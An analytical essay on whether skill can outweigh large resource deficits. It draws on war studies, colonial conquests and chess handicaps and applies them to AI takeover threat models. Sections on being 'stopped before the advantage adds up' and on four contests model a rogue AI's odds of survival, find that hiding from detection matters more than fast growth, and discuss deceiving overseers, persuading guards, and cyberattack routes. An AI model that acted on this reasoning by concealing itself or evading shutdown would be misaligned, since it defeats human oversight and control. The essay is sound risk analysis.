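In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that measures such as population and army size predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than coin flips. He argues that many results depended on whether troops had mastered a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers disperse, use cover, and move in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to keep them under cover. Defenders spread out in depth and keep reserves.

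Two of Biddle's cases show how much this could outweigh numbers. In March 1918 the Germans, with only a slight numerical advantage on the Western Front, broke through British defences that had too little depth and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with three armoured divisions and heavy bombers. They greatly outnumbered the Germans but gained only about seven miles against a deep, prepared defence. The cases are persuasive evidence that method matters, but Biddle chose them to test the theory, and two battles are too few to show how often skill would overcome such odds.

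In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about 200 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power. He measured power as population multiplied by armed forces, so a side with a little over three times as much of each would qualify. The stronger side won 71% of these wars. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 154 points, or two skill levels, which is small for such a large material advantage. The weaker side's share of victories rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

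Arreguín-Toft attributes many of the upsets to the choice of strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When one side used regular forces and the other fought a guerrilla war, the weaker side won 63% of the time. This is evidence that strategy matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because the weaker side often had more at stake and could win by holding out until the stronger side withdrew. Weak states also tend to avoid wars they expect to lose, so these win rates overstate the chances of a weak side picked at random.

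### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The conquests of the early sixteenth century are the most extreme cases people cite. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and overthrew the Aztec Empire in about two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men and seized other ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean.

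Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that these conquests refute the idea that a group can take over only if it has more power than all its opponents combined. The invaders had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the cunning in strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. The invaders knew which promises they could break, and their opponents often misjudged what the invaders would dare to do.

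Cortés was less outnumbered at the decisive battle. Kokotajlo puts his army in the final assault on the Aztec capital at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule and had armies of their own, removed most of the handicap before the assault began. Recruiting them took skill, but it worked only because the empire already had so many enemies. Similarly, at Plassey in Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive's force of about 3,000 men defeated an army of some 50,000 after one of its commanders had secretly agreed not to fight.

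Critics replied that disease was a major cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed soldiers and leaders during the war, and an epidemic had probably helped to start the civil war that divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that an empire that lost 90% of its strength would still be far stronger than a few hundred invaders. One critic thought this relied too much on numbers of people, since an empire whose chain of command has collapsed may be unable to use the people it has left. However, the population took many decades to fall by something like 90%, and the epidemic of 1520 also killed Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo at first limited the conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

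The objection about disease does not apply to Albuquerque's conquests, but they support a narrower claim, because the Portuguese captured ports, where their ships and guns counted most, and did not conquer the large states inland.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because several other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto spent years in what is now the southeastern United States with more than 600 men and conquered nothing. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo replies that there were few failures, and that three such successes from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. The successes are too many to put down to luck alone, but the failures make it hard to say how often a small force with these advantages would win.

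A rating system for war would need the same commanders to fight many times under similar conditions. Most fight only a few major battles, against different enemies and with changing weapons. Winners also acquire the losers' land, taxes and soldiers, so later victories may owe more to resources than to skill. Exercises offer more repetition. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a resident force fights one visiting brigade after another on ground it knows well, and it usually wins. That shows a lasting advantage from practice, but the exercises leave out the surrenders, defections and deaths from disease that occur in real wars.

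War therefore looks deep enough that a better-trained army can beat a larger one, and even deeper when leaders can divide their enemies and recruit allies. The evidence for this extra depth comes mostly from a few campaigns in which skill, technology, disease and local politics all favoured the same side.

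## Is the real world a deep game, and what follows for AI power

If real-world competition is a deep game, with many skill levels above the best humans, an AI system at those levels could overcome large deficits in money, people and weapons. If there are few such levels, the side with more resources usually wins, however clever its opponent.

As in chess, the size of the handicap matters as much as the depth of the game, and nobody knows how many rating points of skill it would take to make up for having no army.

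In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal concludes that a large enough shortage of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. That must be true at the extreme, since an engine with only a king can't checkmate anyone. But titotal accepts that we can learn very little from the chess games about how large the shortage has to be. The real-world equivalent of an extra queen would have to be far more than 30% more people, because generals have won battles against worse odds. The handicap that chess engines can overcome has also grown since then, and engines trained for handicap games now give a queen to players much stronger than titotal.

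### The case for many levels above humans

Unlike chess, the real world has secret information, new technology and betrayal, which are among the features that titotal lists as favouring the smarter side. Players can also gain resources as they go, or change the rules. A company that is short of money can borrow it, find a partner or lobby for a different law, whereas a chess player who is short of a queen has to promote a pawn.

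Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that extra intelligence can achieve a lot even though many problems become drastically harder as they grow. Chess and Go are hard in this sense, yet programs beat every human at both. A competitor who is slightly better at each step can end up far ahead, because small advantages multiply. If a result depends on seven stages and someone does 10% better at each, the final output is nearly twice as large (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). Software is also easy to copy. Training a world-class Go player takes at least 15 years, but running a second copy of a Go program takes only another computer.

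Other writers think people have trouble seeing the skill levels above their own. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky describes Mr Humman, a small-town chess player who gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master. That would put him one skill level below the master, who beats him while playing two other games and editing an essay. Humman knows about forks, skewers and pawn structure and can't think what else there is to learn, so he decides that they are both "top-tier" players and that the master is merely faster. He later says much the same about human intelligence.

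Some readers found Humman too foolish to stand for real sceptics. The story is still right that failing to imagine a better player is no evidence that none exists. But it isn't evidence that one does exist either, and an adult playing tic-tac-toe is right to see no level above their own. Yudkowsky's better argument is that human brains have physical limits. The width of the mother's hips limits their size, and they run on about 20 watts, while a machine could fill a large building. That is a good reason to expect better thinkers, but how many more contests they would win depends on the contests.

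A reader of titotal's essay compared people in the "game" of real life to a four-year-old playing their third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. The reader's evidence was how often people turn out, in hindsight, to have acted badly. Hindsight exaggerates how badly people play, because some decisions fail through bad luck. A mistake is evidence that a higher skill level is possible only if a better player could have avoided it with the information available at the time.

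Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that it is possible to be more skilled than the best humans. In 2026 AI systems solved important problems that mathematicians had not. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to two sceptics, cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. It also cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Human experts were evidently not near the limit in either field. The mathematical results helped to change the mind of de Neufville, who had doubted that language models could produce insights close to the frontier of knowledge.

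Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. A general with 500 plans, one of which would work, has no such checker and may get to try only one plan.

### The case for few levels

In a set of slides on AI and work, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into three kinds. Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, writers by limits intrinsic to writing, and medical researchers by missing knowledge. More computation helps most with the first kind, and Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

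Narayanan and Kapoor develop this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect trained people to be close to the limit of what is possible both in forecasting and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They also think the need for experiments will slow AI down wherever knowledge is missing. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could lose games without consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to limit each round of learning on real roads for safety.

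The time experiments take can limit how much faster thinking speeds up a project. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A system that did all the thinking instantly would shorten the project only from ten years to eight. To shorten it further, the system would have to make the trials faster or need fewer of them.

Yudkowsky answers that a much better thinker would need fewer experiments. People have often thought of a technology years after it first became practical. AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes that once took painstaking laboratory work, and some viruses designed with AI to infect bacteria worked on the first try. If better predictions halved the trials as well, the drug would take four years instead of ten. But proteins are a favourable case, because decades of laboratory work had produced the data to learn from. No comparable data exist for,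 say, the effects of an untried economic policy.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability limits how far ahead skill can help. Looking further ahead takes more skill up to a point, but after that even the best forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer, whose designs others can test, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take ten years to prove right or wrong.

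As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on an army entrance test. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors scored 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If fast, accurate thinking were the key to running a large firm, Barak and Edelman would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

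The same data also give some support to the other side, because executives' scores rose with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest. Boards also choose people for their ambition, experience and contacts, so we can learn little from the scores about what a system far outside the human range could do. Some technical work also involves very long-term planning. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

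Gwern responds to unpredictability with a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. In the earlier example of an election race that shifts by 2 points in a typical month, nobody can foresee the roughly 8 points of movement over 16 months. But a campaign that could correct each month's shift as it happened would usually stay within a couple of points of its target. Skill counts for much more in those monthly decisions than in a 16-month forecast. However, corrections take money and staff, and the rival campaign is making its own, so a side with few resources may be left trying to predict shifts it can't control.

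Recent tests of AI agents also give the sceptics some support. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

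Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on their own answer may judge a different one harshly. More importantly, the test measured how good agents were in mid-2026. Their results don't show that the task has few levels of skill, just as a beginner losing every game doesn't show that chess has few.

### Does a bigger game have more levels?

Much of the case that the real world is a deep game rests on the enormous number of things one can do in it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a modest conclusion from chess, where AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. A commenter replied that the trend across games matters more. The best programs look more impressive as the options multiply from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go, and the real world has far more options than Go.

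The trend does not hold above the level of the best humans. Judging by Shin's match, Go is no deeper than chess at that level.

Extra options add skill levels only if a better player can tell which are good and the opponent can't easily copy or neutralise them. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,001 gestures, each of which beats half of the others, anyone who chooses at random breaks even on average against every opponent. Investors who buy an index fund protect themselves from cleverer investors in a similar way.

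Chess engines beat everyone largely by carrying out well-known ideas with fewer mistakes, so AlphaZero's familiar openings aren't evidence that chess is shallow. An AI system could likewise outdo a company or a government by doing ordinary things more reliably, without any plan that people would find incomprehensible.

### Stopped before the advantage adds up

Even in a deep game, a more skilled side needs time to overcome a large handicap, and it may not get that time. Suppose an AI system starts with a thousandth of its opponents' resources and doubles that fraction every six months. It needs ten doublings, or five years, to catch up. If the opponents have a 5% chance each month of finding it and shutting it down, it has less than a 5% chance of lasting that long.

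Doubling every three months instead would raise its chance of survival to 21%. Cutting the monthly risk from 5% to 0.5%, while still doubling every six months, would raise it to 74%. With these numbers, a system gains more from hiding well than from growing fast. The real risk would change over time, since a larger operation is easier to notice but may be harder to stop.

Several of titotal's readers replied that a capable system wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, and that catching a deceiver is itself a contest of intelligence. This is probably the most important objection to titotal's picture of the world's armies lined up against a single system, because armies are no handicap to the system if nobody knows to use them. But the system would have to go undetected every month for years while relying on people for its electricity and hardware, and its opponents would need to catch it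 only once. After that, titotal argues, it would be hard for the system to outthink a missile heading for its server farm.

### AI systems on the other side

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI system with its own long-term plans would face people who also have AI. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have a decisive advantage. titotal similarly suggests that a weaker but controllable AI, working with people, might defeat a much smarter one that had gone rogue.

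Suppose the rogue system is five skill levels, or 350 rating points, stronger than the defenders' system, and the defenders' extra resources are worth 500 points. The rating formula then gives the rogue a 30% chance of winning, or 76% if it is ten levels stronger. So defenders with this resource advantage would probably win even with a weaker AI, as long as it isn't too far behind.

The AI also has to be on the side of the people using it, and they have to let it act. *ai is not normal technology* objects that treating people and their AI tools as a single player credits the people with every improvement in the tools. In chess, human partners once helped engines but now add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman offers to team up with the master, who declines because explaining a position to Humman would take longer than solving it.

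Defenders who approve every move may therefore waste much of their system's skill, but if they don't, they are relying on its loyalty. To avoid this, Barak and Edelman propose using systems trained for short tasks and checking the results. That should work well for a software repair, which engineers can test before they install it, but less well for advice on how to handle a hostile government.

### Four contests

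The real world contains many contests, so it is more useful to ask which one the two sides are in, how long it lasts and how far behind the weaker side starts than to ask how deep the world is as a whole. The table gives rough judgments for four contests in which an AI system might be more skilled than its opponents but have fewer resources.

| Contest | Room above the best humans | How much a shortage of resources matters | Effect of a longer contest |
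|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Some for changing opinions, perhaps little for getting people to harm their own interests | Little, because talk is cheap | Gives time to build trust, but also to become suspicious |
| Research | Large where answers can be checked, uncertain elsewhere | A lot where experiments are slow or expensive | Discoveries build on one another |
| Cyberattack | Probably large while software has unknown flaws | Less than in war, because one flaw may be enough | Defenders find and repair flaws |
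| Open war | Some, in planning, speed and coordination | Usually a great deal | Favours the side that can replace its losses |

The evidence on persuasion depends on what the listener stands to lose. *ai is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by agreeing with a debater. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even when a test involves a sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, it is one people often make willingly. Barak and Edelman compare the problem to talking a dog out of a bone. A system that could approach millions of people would find some who were easy to persuade, but it might need the cooperation of one particular guard or engineer.

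A cyberattacker can choose among many routes. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the mail, tapping cables and planting weaknesses in software. These methods required the agency's money and legal powers but no mathematical breakthrough. Defenders can make the contest shallower. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write far more software with mathematical proofs of its security. If a proof covers every way into a system, even a perfect attacker can't break in.

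The case that resources decide the result is strongest for war, although in Arreguín-Toft's data a tenfold material advantage was worth only about two skill levels. Those wars were between human societies that could all raise armies and feed themselves. An AI system that needs its enemy's power stations starts much further behind. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reasons for expecting slow change don't settle the question for war.

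Dividing the world into separate contests overlooks how winnings carry over from one to another. A system could steal money in a cyberattack, spend it on research and use the results to gain allies, without fighting a war it would lose. But each extra stage is another chance to fail. A plan with five stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, works only about a third of the time. A good planner would look for fewer stages or for ways to recover when one goes wrong.

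### Evidence that would shift each side

Forecasting is a useful source of evidence because it tests how far ahead anyone can see. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, about a year sooner than *ai is not normal technology* had predicted, but matching them is consistent with both views. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the next step is to learn how well this success carries over to less traditional questions. Some of these concern how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash.

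A planner needs answers to that kind of question. If AI systems became much better than people at answering them several years ahead, Barak and Edelman's argument would be much weaker. If the systems' forecasts stayed near the human level while they kept improving at everything else, that would suggest that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly with newer systems. The sceptics should doubt their view if the original authors begin to prefer the agents' answers to their own. If several more generations of models solve ever harder mathematical problems and still fail these tests, people who expect great depth everywhere should become less confident. The useful experiments on persuasion would test whether people can be persuaded to give up something they really want to keep.

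The most direct test would copy the handicap games. Researchers could have a stronger and a weaker AI system compete at running a simulated business or attacking and defending a computer network, then cut the stronger one's budget until the results were even. They would repeat this with better and better systems against the same weaker one. If the break-even budget kept falling, from a half to a tenth to a hundredth, skill would be replacing resources in that contest. If it levelled off at a third, the contest would be shallow above the skill level where that happened. Leela's results suggest that the stronger system should first train on a small budget.
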